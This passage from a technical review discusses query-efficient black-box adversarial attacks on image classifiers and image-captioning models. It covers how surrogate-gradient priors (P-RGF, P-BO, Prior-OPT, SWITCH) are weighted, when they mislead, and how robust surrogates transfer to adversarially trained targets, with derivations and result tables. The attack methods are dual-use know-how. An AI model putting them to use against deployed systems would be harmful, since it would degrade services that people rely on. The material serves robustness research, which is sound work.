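All twelve combinations did worse than no prior. Against ViT-B/16, the Swin transformer beat the best convolutional surrogate by 9 points, while against the two convolutional targets it ranged from 1 point worse than that surrogate to 2 points better. This is consistent with gradients aligning better within an architecture family, but the attack on ViT-B/16 still did about 10 points worse with the Swin prior than with no surrogate.

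The same fixed weight, λ = 1, helped on CIFAR-10. With a wide residual network as surrogate, P-BO reduced the average number of queries from 83 to 16 against ResNet-50, from 93 to 25 against DenseNet-121 and from 81 to 14 against SENet-18, and success rates stayed above 99%. Cheng and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference to ImageNet models being less similar to each other. This is plausible, but they infer the similarity from how the attack behaves and do not measure the correlation between the losses.

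### Captioning models

The roles of the two methods reversed when the targets were models that describe images in words. The attacks used 120 captioned pictures against InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl and VPGTrans, with MiniGPT-4, also a model of this kind, as the surrogate. An attack succeeded if the new caption no longer contained a chosen word for the main object or a similar word.

| Target | RGF | P-RGF | Bayesian optimization, no prior | P-BO, λ = 1 |
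|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 35.0% | 54.2% | 68.3% | 95.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 46.7% | 34.2% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| VPGTrans | 28.3% | 39.2% | 45.8% | 91.7% |

On mPLUG-Owl, using the surrogate's gradient lowered the success rate from 46.7% with RGF to 34.2% with P-RGF. Yet the same surrogate improved P-BO on that target, even at full weight. P-RGF's successful attacks took a median of 91 queries, compared with 317 for RGF, so the gradient seems to have helped on some images and hurt on others.

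The difference is 15 images out of 120, which is too few to be sure that the prior would also hurt on another sample. If the effect is real, setting the weight from a measured α doesn't always protect an attack. That measurement uses small steps around the current image, so it may not predict the loss well over the attack's longer steps. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

Cheng and colleagues (2024) do not describe any of these captioning models or the three ImageNet targets as adversarially trained. A prior can therefore mislead an attack even when the surrogate and target do not differ in robustness training.

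### Searches that cannot leave the surrogates' span

Some attacks probe only along surrogate gradients, so they cannot reduce the weight on the prior. Their estimates stay within the span of those gradients, which is every direction that adding and scaling them can produce. If the surrogates' gradients are orthogonal to one another, the estimate quality cannot exceed the sum of their squared cosines with the target's gradient, however many queries the attacker sends. Random probes in the full space have no such limit. On CIFAR-10, nine surrogates with a cosine α of 0.05 each would cap the quality at 0.0225, which about 71 random probes would match. With more probes than that, a random search would recover more of the gradient than even a perfect search of the surrogates' span.

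The subspace attack of Yan and colleagues is less rigid because it recomputes the surrogates' gradients, and so searches a different span, at every step. It can still get stuck on images where the span is nearly orthogonal to the target's gradient at every step. On their wide residual network for CIFAR-10, the attack without random dropping failed on 9.6% of images, compared with 1.2% for Bandits-TD, which uses a similar optimization procedure but no surrogate. Among successful attacks, the subspace attack used a median of 48 queries, compared with 266 for Bandits-TD.

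Whether this prior was misleading depends on how much weight failures get. If each failure counts as the full 10,000 queries, the subspace attack averaged about 1,429 queries per image and Bandits-TD about 824. With random dropping, the subspace attack averaged about 421.

Searching in fewer dimensions does not by itself harm an attack. Yan and colleagues first restricted Bandits-style attacks to random subspaces of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, with a limit of 2,000 queries. Failure rates and query counts barely changed once the subspace had more than 500 dimensions. Restricting the search to a handful of surrogate gradients is harmful because they leave out most of the target's gradient. Adding random vectors to them did not help much, perhaps because each random vector recovers so little of what is missing.

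### Strong bias when the attacker sees only labels

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can't measure a slope, so a bad prior is harder to detect. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) studied this case in *Guessing Smart* by adding a surrogate to the Boundary Attack. That attack starts from an image that the target assigns to the wrong class and gradually moves it toward the original image. At each step it tries a random sideways move along the decision boundary and keeps it only if the label stays wrong.

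Brunner and colleagues mix the random move η with the surrogate's gradient η_s, after removing the part of the gradient that points away from the original image:

η_biased = (1 − w) · η + w · η_s

Both vectors have length one, and w sets the strength of the bias. At a w of 0.5, half the squared length of the move lies along the surrogate's direction, as with a λ of 0.5 in P-RGF. They warn that if the surrogate's attacks do not transfer at all, its gradient points in a "bogus direction" and a high w makes the attack less efficient. They found that w values up to 0.5 generally worked well.

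A gradient with the wrong sign does no harm in P-RGF, but it slows the Boundary Attack. The attack's only feedback is that the label changed, so it rejects the move and tries another one biased in the same wrong direction. The random part of each move still lets the search go elsewhere, so Brunner and colleagues expect a poor surrogate to slow their attack down, whereas a pure transfer attack would fail.

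Their experiments give only faint signs of harm. They ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a standard Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, from which a plain transfer attack succeeded only 9% of the time. They tried the surrogate alone and together with two other biases, one toward smooth noise patterns and one toward the regions where the current and original images differ most. Measuring success at six query counts gave 24 comparisons with and without the surrogate.

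The surrogate raised the success rate in 18 of these and lowered it in 2. The larger drop occurred with both other biases active, where success after 10,000 queries was 69% with the surrogate and 72% without it. With 1,000 images, a 3-point gap could easily be chance, and by 15,000 queries the attack with the surrogate was ahead, 85% to 80%. On at least one image, a cello that the attack was trying to turn into a black stork, the surrogate on its own seemed to make the result worse.

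### Standard surrogates against defended targets

Adversarial training should make a misleading prior more likely, since it appears to lower α, and any fixed weight on the prior does more harm when α is low. But the experiments that come closest to testing this don't show a prior performing worse than no prior.

Yan and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples from an ensemble of four other models, using standard ResNets as surrogates and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). Compared with Bandits-TD, their attack reduced average queries by 35%, from 931 to 607, and the failure rate from 3.2% to 2.6%. On an ordinary Inception-v3, it reduced queries by 48% and the failure rate from 4.2% to 1.1%. Adversarial training therefore made the prior less useful but not harmful. However, this target was hardly robust, since both attacks fooled it on about 97% of images. The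 robust models on RobustBench are far harder to fool.

Cheng and colleagues (2019) tested P-RGF with a smoothed surrogate gradient on three defences that do not use adversarial training. The prior raised RGF's success rate from 41.5% to 61.4% against JPEG compression and from 19.5% to 60.4% against random resizing and padding. Both defences classified images with a standard Inception-v3, so the surrogate's gradient may have stayed fairly well aligned with the target's. Against a network that first removes noise from the image, success rose only from 50.3% to 51.4%, although the average number of queries fell by a fifth.

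Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested P-BO on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models but used only robust surrogates, arguing that a standard model would hardly help. They did test the reverse mismatch, with an adversarially trained surrogate and standard targets. With λ at 1, the attack averaged 84 queries on ResNet-50, 73 on DenseNet-121 and 66 on SENet-18, compared with 83, 93 and 81 without a prior. The success rate on SENet-18 fell from 99.7% to 99.0%. With a standard surrogate, the attack had averaged 16, 25 and 14 queries on the same targets, so the difference in training removed most of the prior's benefit on DenseNet-121 and SENet-18 and all of it on ResNet-50.

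## Lowering the weight of an unreliable surrogate direction

An attacker usually can't tell in advance which images will make a surrogate misleading, so any fixed prior weight will be wrong for some images. P-RGF and P-BO instead each use a formula to set the weight during the attack, from the scores the target returns. Other attacks change direction when the surrogate's gradient fails, without computing a weight.

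### The best weight for P-RGF

With λ again the share of each probe's squared length that lies along the surrogate's gradient v, the matrix C that describes P-RGF's probing is

C = λ · vvᵀ + (1 − λ)/(D − 1) · (I − vvᵀ)

The best λ is the one that gives the highest estimate quality Q. The derivation is shorter with the ratio t of the probing along v to the probing along any one of the other directions. Plain RGF has t = 1, and λ = t/(t + D − 1). The theorem for Q then becomes

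1/Q = (1 − 1/q) · (α²t² + 1 − α²)/(α²t + 1 − α²)² + (1/q) · (t + D − 1)/(α²t + 1 − α²)

The first term is smallest at t = 1, where the average estimate points exactly along the target's gradient. It grows as a larger t tilts that average toward v. The second term comes from sampling noise. It shrinks as t grows, provided that α² is above 1/D, because the slope along v is then larger than the slope along a typical random direction. The best t is the point at which more tilt would add as much error as it removes noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

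t = (1 − α²)/α² · (α²M − 1)/(2q − 1 − α²M), with M = D + 2q − 2

Converting t back to λ gives the three-part formula that Cheng and colleagues (2019) use:

- λ = 0 if α² ≤ 1/M
- λ = (1 − α²)(α²M − 1) / (2qDα² − DMα⁴ − 1) if α² lies between the two thresholds
- λ = 1 if α² ≥ (2q − 1)/M

For Inception-v3 and 50 probes, the thresholds are cosines of about 0.0019 and 0.0192. Below the lower threshold, P-RGF probes only in directions perpendicular to v. This is nearly the same as RGF, since the gradient's component along v accounts for less than four millionths of its squared norm. Above the upper threshold, P-RGF sends no probes and steps along v, so the step uses only the queries needed to measure α.

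Between the thresholds, the best weight stays small over most of the range and then climbs steeply. It is 0.013 at an α of 0.01, 0.025 at 0.015 and 0.08 at 0.018, and it reaches 1 at 0.0192. A small weight is enough at first because all 50 probes share the same component along v, which adds up in their average, while their random components mostly cancel. The best weight also falls as the number of probes rises, because there is less noise to remove. With 500 probes and an α of 0.01, it is 0.001 instead of 0.013.

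The surrogate with an α of 0.005 was harmful at a fixed weight of 0.5. At the best weight it does no harm, but it improves on plain RGF only as much as 1.3 extra random probes would. A step along v alone would be worth 6.7 random probes at this α, so even perfect use of the surrogate could add little to 50 of them.

### Measuring α during the attack

The formula needs α, which P-RGF measures with about two queries per step. That is more than the 1.3 probes the surrogate saves in the example above.

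Almost all of the error in α comes from the length of the target's gradient, which the attack estimates from ten random directions. The squared slope along a random direction, multiplied by D, varies like the square of a normal variable. The average of ten such squares has a standard deviation of √(2/10), or 45% of its mean, and taking the square root halves the relative error to about 22%. Underestimating the length makes the measured α too large, so the errors skew upward. The measured α is between 0.74 and 1.59 times the true value 90% of the time, and on average it is 8% too high.

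These errors do little damage. If the attack estimates an α of 0.005 as 0.008, it sets λ to 0.011 instead of 0.009, and the root quality falls by less than 0.1%. The most harmful errors occur near the upper threshold. If the attack estimates an α of 0.012 as 0.0192, it steps along v alone. That step has a cosine of 0.012, compared with the 0.015 that 50 well-weighted probes would have given, but it saves 50 queries. An unlucky estimate lasts for ten steps because the attack doesn't measure the length again until then.

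During the attacks on Inception-v3, the surrogate's gradient became less aligned with the target model's gradient, possibly because the early steps use up the weaknesses that the two models share. As alignment fell, the average best weight decreased from step to step. P-RGF's estimate kept a higher cosine similarity to the target's gradient than the surrogate's gradient did. Averaged over the attack, the adaptive weight gave a higher cosine similarity than any fixed weight.

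### Measuring the surrogate and the random probes separately

Adapting λ still leaves P-RGF with an inefficiency. Each probe mixes v with a random direction, so the attack measures the slope along v 50 times over, and the result hides much of what the random parts find. The appendix of the 2019 paper contains an alternative called gradient averaging. It runs plain RGF, scales the estimate to length one and takes a weighted average with the surrogate's gradient:

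ĝ = μ · v + (1 − μ) · ĝ_RGF

The best μ is close to α/(α + β), where β is the typical cosine between the RGF estimate and the true gradient, about 0.0137 in the running example. Each direction's weight is therefore proportional to its alignment with the true gradient. The two directions are almost orthogonal, so their squared cosines with the true gradient add up, and Q is close to α² + β².

The table compares the root qualities of the two methods on an Inception-v3 input, assuming that averaging always sends its 50 probes.

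| Alignment α | Best λ | P-RGF at best λ | Averaging at best μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0137 | 0.0137 |
| 0.002 | 0.0007 | 0.0137 | 0.0138 |
| 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.0138 | 0.0145 |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.0146 | 0.0169 |
| 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.0163 | 0.0203 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0242 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0518 |

Averaging is at least as good at every alignment, with the largest advantage at intermediate ones. In the experiments, it skips its probes and steps along v alone once μ reaches 0.41, which corresponds to an α of 0.0097, half of P-RGF's threshold. At that point v is still a worse direction than the one 50 random probes would find, but the step uses almost no queries.

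The ℓ∞ experiments tested adaptation on standard targets with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). They used the same 1,000 ImageNet images, ResNet-152 surrogate and 10,000-query limit as the ℓ2 experiments. Each entry gives the average number of queries, with the success rate in brackets.

| Target | Search space | No prior | P-RGF, λ = 0.5 | P-RGF, adaptive λ | Averaging, adaptive μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
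| Inception-v3 | full | 1,565 (94.4%) | 1,578 (85.4%) | 979 (93.8%) | 974 (94.8%) |
| VGG-16 | full | 1,064 (98.8%) | 1,180 (92.2%) | 635 (98.5%) | 560 (98.5%) |
| ResNet-50 | full | 990 (99.4%) | 1,046 (95.1%) | 507 (99.0%) | 490 (99.3%) |
| Inception-v3 | coarse grid | 1,034 (97.2%) | 1,403 (91.2%) | 812 (97.3%) | 772 (98.4%) |
| VGG-16 | coarse grid | 502 (100.0%) | 1,008 (98.0%) | 370 (99.7%) | 374 (99.7%) |
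| ResNet-50 | coarse grid | 595 (99.7%) | 852 (97.3%) | 388 (99.6%) | 365 (99.6%) |

A fixed weight of 0.5 made the prior misleading in all six rows, but with an adaptive weight the same surrogate cut the average number of queries by 21% to 49%. P-RGF's success rate was still slightly below RGF's in five rows, by at most 0.6 percentage points, or six images. This difference doesn't change the comparison, because adaptive P-RGF still averages fewer queries even if each failure counts as 10,000. The formula for the adaptive weight doesn't rule out such a small loss, because it maximises the accuracy of one step without accounting for where a series of steps will end.

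### P-BO's weight

P-BO needs its own rule, because its prior is the surrogate's whole loss function f′. At full weight, the prior tightens the bound on regret only if the two losses are strongly correlated. Cheng and colleagues (2024) therefore start the model of the target's loss at λf′ and look for the λ that makes the remaining difference f − λf′ smallest. The minimum lies at

λ = ⟨f, f′⟩ / ‖f′‖²

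where ⟨f, f′⟩ is the inner product that belongs to the kernel's norm. At this λ,

‖f − λf′‖² = (1 − ρ²) · ‖f‖²

with ρ again the correlation between the two losses. The right-hand side is never larger than ‖f‖², so with the ideal weight the bound is never looser than it would be without a surrogate. The gain is small when the losses are weakly related, however. The ideal weight tightens the bound by 0.5% at a ρ of 0.1 and by 13% at a ρ of 0.5.

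The attacker doesn't know f and so can't compute the ideal weight. The attack estimates it from the images it has already queried. Among all functions that pass through the observed losses y, the smoothest one (the one with the smallest norm) has the squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y, where K holds the kernel's value for every pair of queried images. Applying this to the difference between the models gives the estimate

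‖f − λf′‖² ≈ (y − λy′)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − λy′)

where y′ lists the surrogate's losses at the same images. For a fixed kernel, the λ that minimises this expression is y′ᵀK⁻¹y / y′ᵀK⁻¹y′, which is the slope of a regression of the target's losses on the surrogate's. It is also the λ under which the observed losses are most likely in the Gaussian process, and the attack finds it by maximising that likelihood, together with the kernel's settings, before every query.

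The attack first rescales both lists of losses to mean zero and standard deviation one. If the kernel treated the queried images as unrelated, λ would be the correlation coefficient between the two lists. Estimating λ requires no extra queries, because it uses those the attack already sends, starting with ten random images. Early estimates are rough because a correlation computed from 15 images is typically off by 0.2 to 0.3, and the smoothest function through a few points can be much smoother than the real difference.

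The weight started at 1 and by the fifth step averaged about 0.8 against the CIFAR-10 targets and about 0.4 against the ImageNet targets. It was lower for ViT-B/16 than for Inception-v3 and MobileNet-v2. The researchers attribute this to the difference between a transformer and their convolutional surrogate. The ordering fits that explanation, but ViT-B/16 may also differ from the surrogate in how it was trained.

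A weight of 0.4 can be consistent with gradient cosines of a few hundredths. The attack favours images at which the surrogate's loss is high, and the two models' losses may rise together over the long steps to those images even if their gradients at the original image are nearly orthogonal.

The adaptive weight removed the harm in every ImageNet comparison. In the full search space, the average number of queries per successful attack fell from 169 without a surrogate to 115 against Inception-v3, from 133 to 95 against MobileNet-v2, and from 219 to 189 against ViT-B/16, the smallest proportional reduction. In the smaller search space, where a full-weight prior had lowered the success rate by 9 to 19 points, the adaptive prior raised it by 0.3 to 1.5 points. These gains are modest, as expected from the formula when losses are weakly correlated.

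The guarantees for the ideal weight don't apply to the estimated one. P-BO also has only one weight for the whole region, so it can't use the surrogate in one part of the region and exclude it in another.

### Prior-OPT

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can't measure a slope from two scores. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies separate measurement to this setting. Its attack, Prior-OPT, searches for the direction θ that minimizes h(θ), the distance from the original image to the nearest misclassified image along θ. The attacker measures h(θ) with a binary search along θ for the point where the label changes, which typically takes tens of queries.

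The earlier attack Sign-OPT avoids most of these searches. For each random direction u it tests whether moving θ slightly toward u lengthens or shortens h, which takes one query, and it adds up the directions with the resulting signs. Prior-OPT uses the same shortcut for its random directions, combining them into a single vector u⊥ of length one. It then measures the slope of h precisely, by binary search, along u⊥ and along each surrogate direction pᵢ:

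ĝ = Σᵢ { [h(θ + σpᵢ) − h(θ)] / σ } · pᵢ + { [h(θ + σu⊥) − h(θ)] / σ } · u⊥

The attack first removes the parts these directions share, so they are all at right angles to one another. Each surrogate's weight is therefore the measured slope along its own direction. If a surrogate's gradient is useless, the slope along it is close to zero and its term contributes almost nothing. The attacker does not set any weights or compute α.

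For a total of q directions, of which s come from surrogates, the average squared cosine between this estimate and the true gradient is

Σαᵢ² + (1 − Σαᵢ²) · [ (2/π)(q − s − 1) + 1 ] / (D − s)

The factor 2/π, about 0.64, reflects the accuracy lost by using only signs for the random directions. Ma and colleagues conclude that s surrogates improve on Sign-OPT whenever Σαᵢ² exceeds about 2s/(πD). For one surrogate and a 224 × 224 image, the threshold is a cosine of 0.002, slightly less than a random direction typically has. Even with a useless surrogate, the estimate is almost as accurate as Sign-OPT's because it still uses the random directions.

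That threshold leaves out the queries used by the binary searches. With 200 directions and one surrogate, Sign-OPT uses about 200 queries for an estimate, and Prior-OPT uses about 239 if each search takes 20. Using the extra 39 queries for more random directions would also improve the estimate, and a surrogate improves it more only if its α is above about 0.013.

The table shows this effect. Each entry is the ℓ2 size of the smallest perturbation found so far, averaged over 1,000 images, so lower is better. Prior-OPT used a standard ResNet-50 as its only surrogate.

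| Target | Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Sign-OPT | 37.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-101 | Prior-OPT | 18.4 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Swin | Sign-OPT | 86.4 | 53.4 | 20.7 | 9.9 |
| Swin | Prior-OPT | 69.4 | 39.4 | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| ViT | Sign-OPT | 51.1 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| ViT | Prior-OPT | 42.8 | 22.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |

Against ResNet-101, a close relative of the surrogate, the prior more than halved the perturbation at every budget. Against Swin, Prior-OPT's lead had almost disappeared by 10,000 queries, and against ViT it fell behind from 5,000 queries on. This pattern is consistent with the surrogate's gradient being useful at first and later dropping below the break-even point, as happened in the P-RGF experiments, although Ma and colleagues don't report α for these attacks. Adding ConViT, a transformer, as a second surrogate reduced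 the perturbation for ViT to 3.6 at 10,000 queries. So when a surrogate's architecture doesn't suit the target, a better-matched surrogate may help more than any adjustment of the weights.

A simpler variant, Prior-Sign-OPT, gives each surrogate direction the same one-query sign test as the random directions. This avoids the binary searches and limits the damage from a bad surrogate to one wasted direction out of 200, but it also limits the benefit of a good one. For a CIFAR-10 image and 200 directions, the variant beats Sign-OPT in theory only if α lies between 0.014 and 0.61. Above that range, the surrogate's gradient should get far more weight than one random direction.

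Ma and colleagues also removed the random directions and kept only the surrogates. In targeted attacks on GC ViT, another transformer, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, the average perturbation was 53.7 after 1,000 queries and 53.4 after 20,000. With the random directions, the average fell from 50.3 to 12.9 over the same range, and Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate, reached 13.2. The random directions guarantee a minimum accuracy, however well the attack weights its surrogates.

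The prior helped most against a target trained very differently from the surrogates. The researchers turned a CLIP model with a transformer image encoder into a 1,000-class classifier by comparing each image with the class names. Within 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT found small enough perturbations for 19.4% of images, and Prior-OPT with a ResNet-50 surrogate did so for 51.4%. Using five ImageNet surrogates raised Prior-OPT's rate to 89.8%. CLIP is not adversarially trained, so this result applies to differences in training data and objective.

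### Changing direction when the surrogate fails

Some attacks replace an unreliable surrogate direction. SWITCH, the attack in *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), also uses scores but doesn't estimate a gradient from them. At each step it tries moving the image along the surrogate's gradient, and if the target's loss doesn't rise, it considers the opposite direction. A step takes only one or two queries, while a P-RGF step that sends probes takes more than 50.

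Reversing should work because the loss is approximately linear near the image, so if it falls along v, it should rise along −v. P-RGF treats an α of −0.1 as being as good as 0.1 for the same reason, which holds only for small steps. If α is close to zero and the loss curves downward, the loss can fall in both directions. In that case, SWITCH_RGF, a variant of the attack, follows an ordinary RGF estimate, so it makes random probes only when both surrogate directions have failed.

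The test needs few queries because it checks only whether the loss rises, but a poor surrogate can pass it. A surrogate with an α of 0.003 raises the loss a little on a short enough step, so the attack accepts the step and never reaches the fallback. The attack then depends on the surrogate's gradient changing usefully from step to step. P-RGF would detect the small α and switch to random probes. SWITCH therefore uses the fewest queries per step, while P-RGF gets the most accurate direction from a given number of probes.

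Yan and colleagues' subspace attack randomly drops hidden units and residual blocks from the surrogate, which gives the attack a new direction each time without using any queries. This serves a similar purpose to a fallback to random directions, which the attack lacks. If one direction is nearly orthogonal to the target's gradient, a later one may not be, which may be why dropping made the attack fail much less often on CIFAR-10.

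Dropout is not guaranteed to help, however, because all the new directions still come from the same few networks. If adversarial training has removed the features that the surrogates rely on, every dropped-out version of a standard surrogate is likely to fail for the same reason. The search can then get stuck, as it did when Ma and colleagues ran an attack on surrogate directions alone and it stalled after its first thousand queries.

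### The evidence on defended targets

Adapting the weight would help most against adversarially trained targets, where standard surrogates align worst. But the "defensive models" in the 2019 P-RGF paper are the three defences described earlier, none of which uses adversarial training. The table, which also includes results for averaging and the coarse grid, gives success rates under an ℓ2 budget within 10,000 queries. The weight was adaptive in every attack that used a surrogate.

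| Defence | Search space | No prior | P-RGF | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | full | 41.5% | 61.4% | 69.4% |
| Random resizing and padding | full | 19.5% | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| Denoising network | full | 50.3% | 51.4% | 66.6% |
| JPEG compression | coarse grid | 70.4% | 81.1% | 80.6% |
| Random resizing and padding | coarse grid | 54.9% | 82.3% | 77.4% |
| Denoising network | coarse grid | 83.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

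The surrogate helped in every row. In the full space, averaging beat P-RGF on all three defences, most clearly on the denoising network, where averaging gained 16 points and P-RGF only 1. This is expected from the comparison of root qualities when the surrogate is moderately aligned. On the coarse grid, P-RGF was slightly ahead. Against the denoising network, the grid alone helped more than the surrogate did in the full space.

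These gains don't show that adaptive weights work against adversarial training, because the first two defences still use a standard classifier. The researchers also didn't test fixed weights on these targets, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from adapting the weight and how much from having a prior at all.

Against an adversarially trained target, an adaptive weight mainly keeps the attack from doing worse than one without a surrogate, which may itself do poorly. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 1,000 queries, plain RGF succeeded on 8.4% to 9.3% of images and Bayesian optimization without a prior on 20.4% to 26.1%. If α is close to zero, a well-chosen weight brings P-RGF or P-BO back to about these rates. To do better, the attacker needs a surrogate whose gradient is better aligned with the target's.

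## Robust surrogates against robust targets

An adversarially trained model is the obvious candidate for a surrogate that aligns better with a robust target. In published experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, replacing standard surrogates with robust ones made most attacks on robust targets succeed several times as often, although the ImageNet attacks still failed on most images. The same replacement weakened attacks on standard targets, so the right surrogate depends on how the target was trained.

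### Why robust models might agree

The toy example with one strong input and 100,000 faint ones shows how training the surrogate robustly, like the target, could restore alignment. The gradients of a standard and a robust classifier have a cosine of 0.30, but two robust classifiers both keep only the strong input, so their gradients have a cosine of 1.

The example can also show why robust models of different architectures might resemble one another more than standard ones do. Suppose each architecture picks up the strong input and a different random half of the faint ones. Two standard classifiers then share about a quarter of the faint inputs, and their cosine is 0.58. Two robust classifiers drop the faint inputs, so their cosine is still 1. This result depends on every architecture finding the same strong features. Real networks could learn different large-scale patterns and still be robust.

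In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, Jones, Springer and Kenyon (2022) argue that robust models are more similar to one another than non-robust models are, but they compare internal representations. Similar representations don't guarantee similar input gradients, so attacks between robust models are a more direct test of a transfer prior.

### Starting points on CIFAR-10

In an early test in 2019, Suya and colleagues ran PGD on a set of local surrogate models and submitted the resulting image to the target, rather than using the surrogates' gradients to estimate the target's. If the target still classified the image correctly, a query attack continued from it. The two query attacks were NES, which estimates gradients from random directions much as RGF does, and AutoZOOM, which searches a compressed version of the image space.

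The targets were a standard DenseNet and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Each experiment used 1,000 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 4,000 queries per image. The table shows the savings in queries per adversarial example found, relative to the same attack started from the original images.

| Target | Local models | Direct transfer | Queries saved, NES | Queries saved, AutoZOOM |
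|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | three standard | 10.1% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Robust | two robust | 40.7% | 32.1% | 20.5% |
| Standard | three standard | 63.6% | 68.9% | 77.1% |
| Standard | two robust | 18.4% | 31.2% | 35.7% |

Only rows with the same target are comparable, because attacks on the standard target had to cause one particular wrong class, while any wrong class counted as a success against the robust target.

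Swapping the standard local models for robust ones also changed the architecture, from three small LeNets to a DenseNet and a ResNet. Suya and colleagues report that deeper standard networks did only slightly better than the LeNets, so depth is unlikely to explain a fourfold increase in transfer.

The query saving for NES looks small next to that increase because failed attacks use so many queries. NES with robust local models succeeded on 45.2% of images, up from 38.0% with standard ones. Attacks on the other 548 of every 1,000 images used the full 4,000 queries each, which alone adds about 4,850 queries to the average per success. About nine tenths of the successes were direct transfers that took a single query.

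Local models can also help an attacker choose which images to attack. Suya and colleagues ordered the images by how easily PGD fooled the local models and submitted the easiest first. With robust local models, finding ten images that fooled the robust target took about 12 queries, compared with 26 in random order. With standard local models, the number fell from 101 to 20. An attacker may therefore be able to use a standard surrogate to identify vulnerable images even when its perturbations rarely transfer.

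### The surrogate swap on ImageNet

Djilani and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for attacks that use one surrogate, running each attack with a standard WideResNet-101-2 and again with a robust model of the same architecture. BASES and TREMBA use several surrogates, so the researchers replaced the ten standard models in BASES and the four in TREMBA with two robust ones, the WideResNet and a Swin-B. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255. Each entry gives the success rate with standard surrogates, then with robust ones.

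| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-18 | Robust ConvNeXt-L | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.62% → 15.96% | 0.98% → 12.44% | 0.60% → 9.67% | 0.51% → 8.94% |
| GHOST | 49.36% → 17.95% | 1.13% → 14.15% | 0.48% → 9.23% | 0.53% → 8.16% |
| LGV | 87.39% → 81.34% | 2.17% → 2.78% | 1.05% → 1.60% | 1.10% → 1.57% |
| BASES | 81.08% → 17.94% | 2.36% → 11.95% | 1.16% → 12.02% | 1.26% → 12.55% |
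| TREMBA | 89.56% → 67.54% | 4.06% → 10.58% | 1.47% → 4.94% | 1.25% → 4.40% |
| Square (no surrogate) | 79.04% | 20.58% | 8.56% | 8.65% |
| AutoAttack (mostly white-box) | about 100% | 50.53% | 25.95% | 25.98% |

Across eleven attacks and four robust targets, robust surrogates raised the success rate by 6.42 percentage points on average (the paper's introduction gives 6.49). Against the standard ResNet-50, standard surrogates did 35.19 points better on average.

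Robust surrogates also changed how these attacks compare with Square, a search that uses no surrogate. Against Swin-L, Square did far better than every attack with standard surrogates. With a robust surrogate, MI-FGSM did slightly better than Square without querying the target before submitting the finished image, and BASES did clearly better. On the robust ResNet-18, however, Square still did better than every attack that used a surrogate.

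LGV was the main exception, and the reason supports the case for matching. Before it attacks, LGV trains its surrogate for several more epochs at a high learning rate and collects models along the way. Djilani and colleagues tested ten models that LGV had collected from the robust WideResNet, and all had 0% robust accuracy. Ten variants that GHOST made by randomly rescaling the skip connections of the same WideResNet averaged 51.54%. The extra training had removed the surrogate's robustness, and with it nearly all of the gain against robust targets. LGV's models also did almost as well as standard surrogates against the standard ResNet-50. Because the LGV and GHOST surrogates started from the same weights, their different results are hard to attribute to architecture or original training data.

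### Why the rates stay low

Even with a robust surrogate, no attack in the comparison succeeded on more than 15% of images against a robust target. Much of this is because the target is hard to attack even with full access. AutoAttack, the best available white-box test, succeeds on only 25.98% of images against Swin-L. BASES succeeds on 12.55%, almost half AutoAttack's rate, and MI-FGSM reaches about a third of it.

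Part of the remaining gap comes from the small gradients of robust models. An attack needs a larger share of the white-box gain to change their predictions, so even a fairly well-aligned surrogate fails on many images where a white-box attack succeeds. A robust surrogate must therefore be much better aligned to reach 9% success against Swin-L than a standard surrogate must be to reach 9% against a standard model.

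### Architecture among robust models

Comparing the ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L targets tests whether architecture matters less once both models are robust. ConvNeXt-L is a convolutional network and Swin-L is a transformer, but the same research group trained both with the same defence, and AutoAttack fools them almost equally often. With a robust convolutional WideResNet as surrogate, MI-FGSM succeeded on 9.67% of images against ConvNeXt-L and 8.94% against Swin-L. For each of the six other iterative attacks that used this WideResNet directly, success rates on the two targets differed by at most 1.1 percentage points.

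The gap was much larger for standard models. In the 2026 benchmark, MI-FGSM with a standard ResNet-50 as surrogate succeeded about twice as often on convolutional networks as on transformers. The two comparisons aren't directly equivalent, because the benchmark used a larger budget and its targets had varied training recipes. The contrast fits the claim that robust models resemble one another across architectures, but ConvNeXt is an easy case because its design borrows several features from transformers.

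Djilani and colleagues measured higher cosines for robust targets when the surrogate was robust too, which is consistent with the similarity claim. But for the claim to hold, robust pairs must also be more alike than standard pairs. Testing that requires comparing the cosine between two robust models with the cosine between two standard models of the same architectures.

Robust models still show family resemblance. BASES added a Swin-B to the WideResNet surrogate. The Swin-B came from the group that trained Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, and BASES beat MI-FGSM by 3.6 points on Swin-L and 2.4 points on ConvNeXt-L. On the robust ResNet-18, which came from another group, BASES did slightly worse than MI-FGSM. BASES also uses queries to adjust its surrogates' weights, so the extra model may not account for all of the difference. If it does, a shared training recipe helped somewhat even across architectures.

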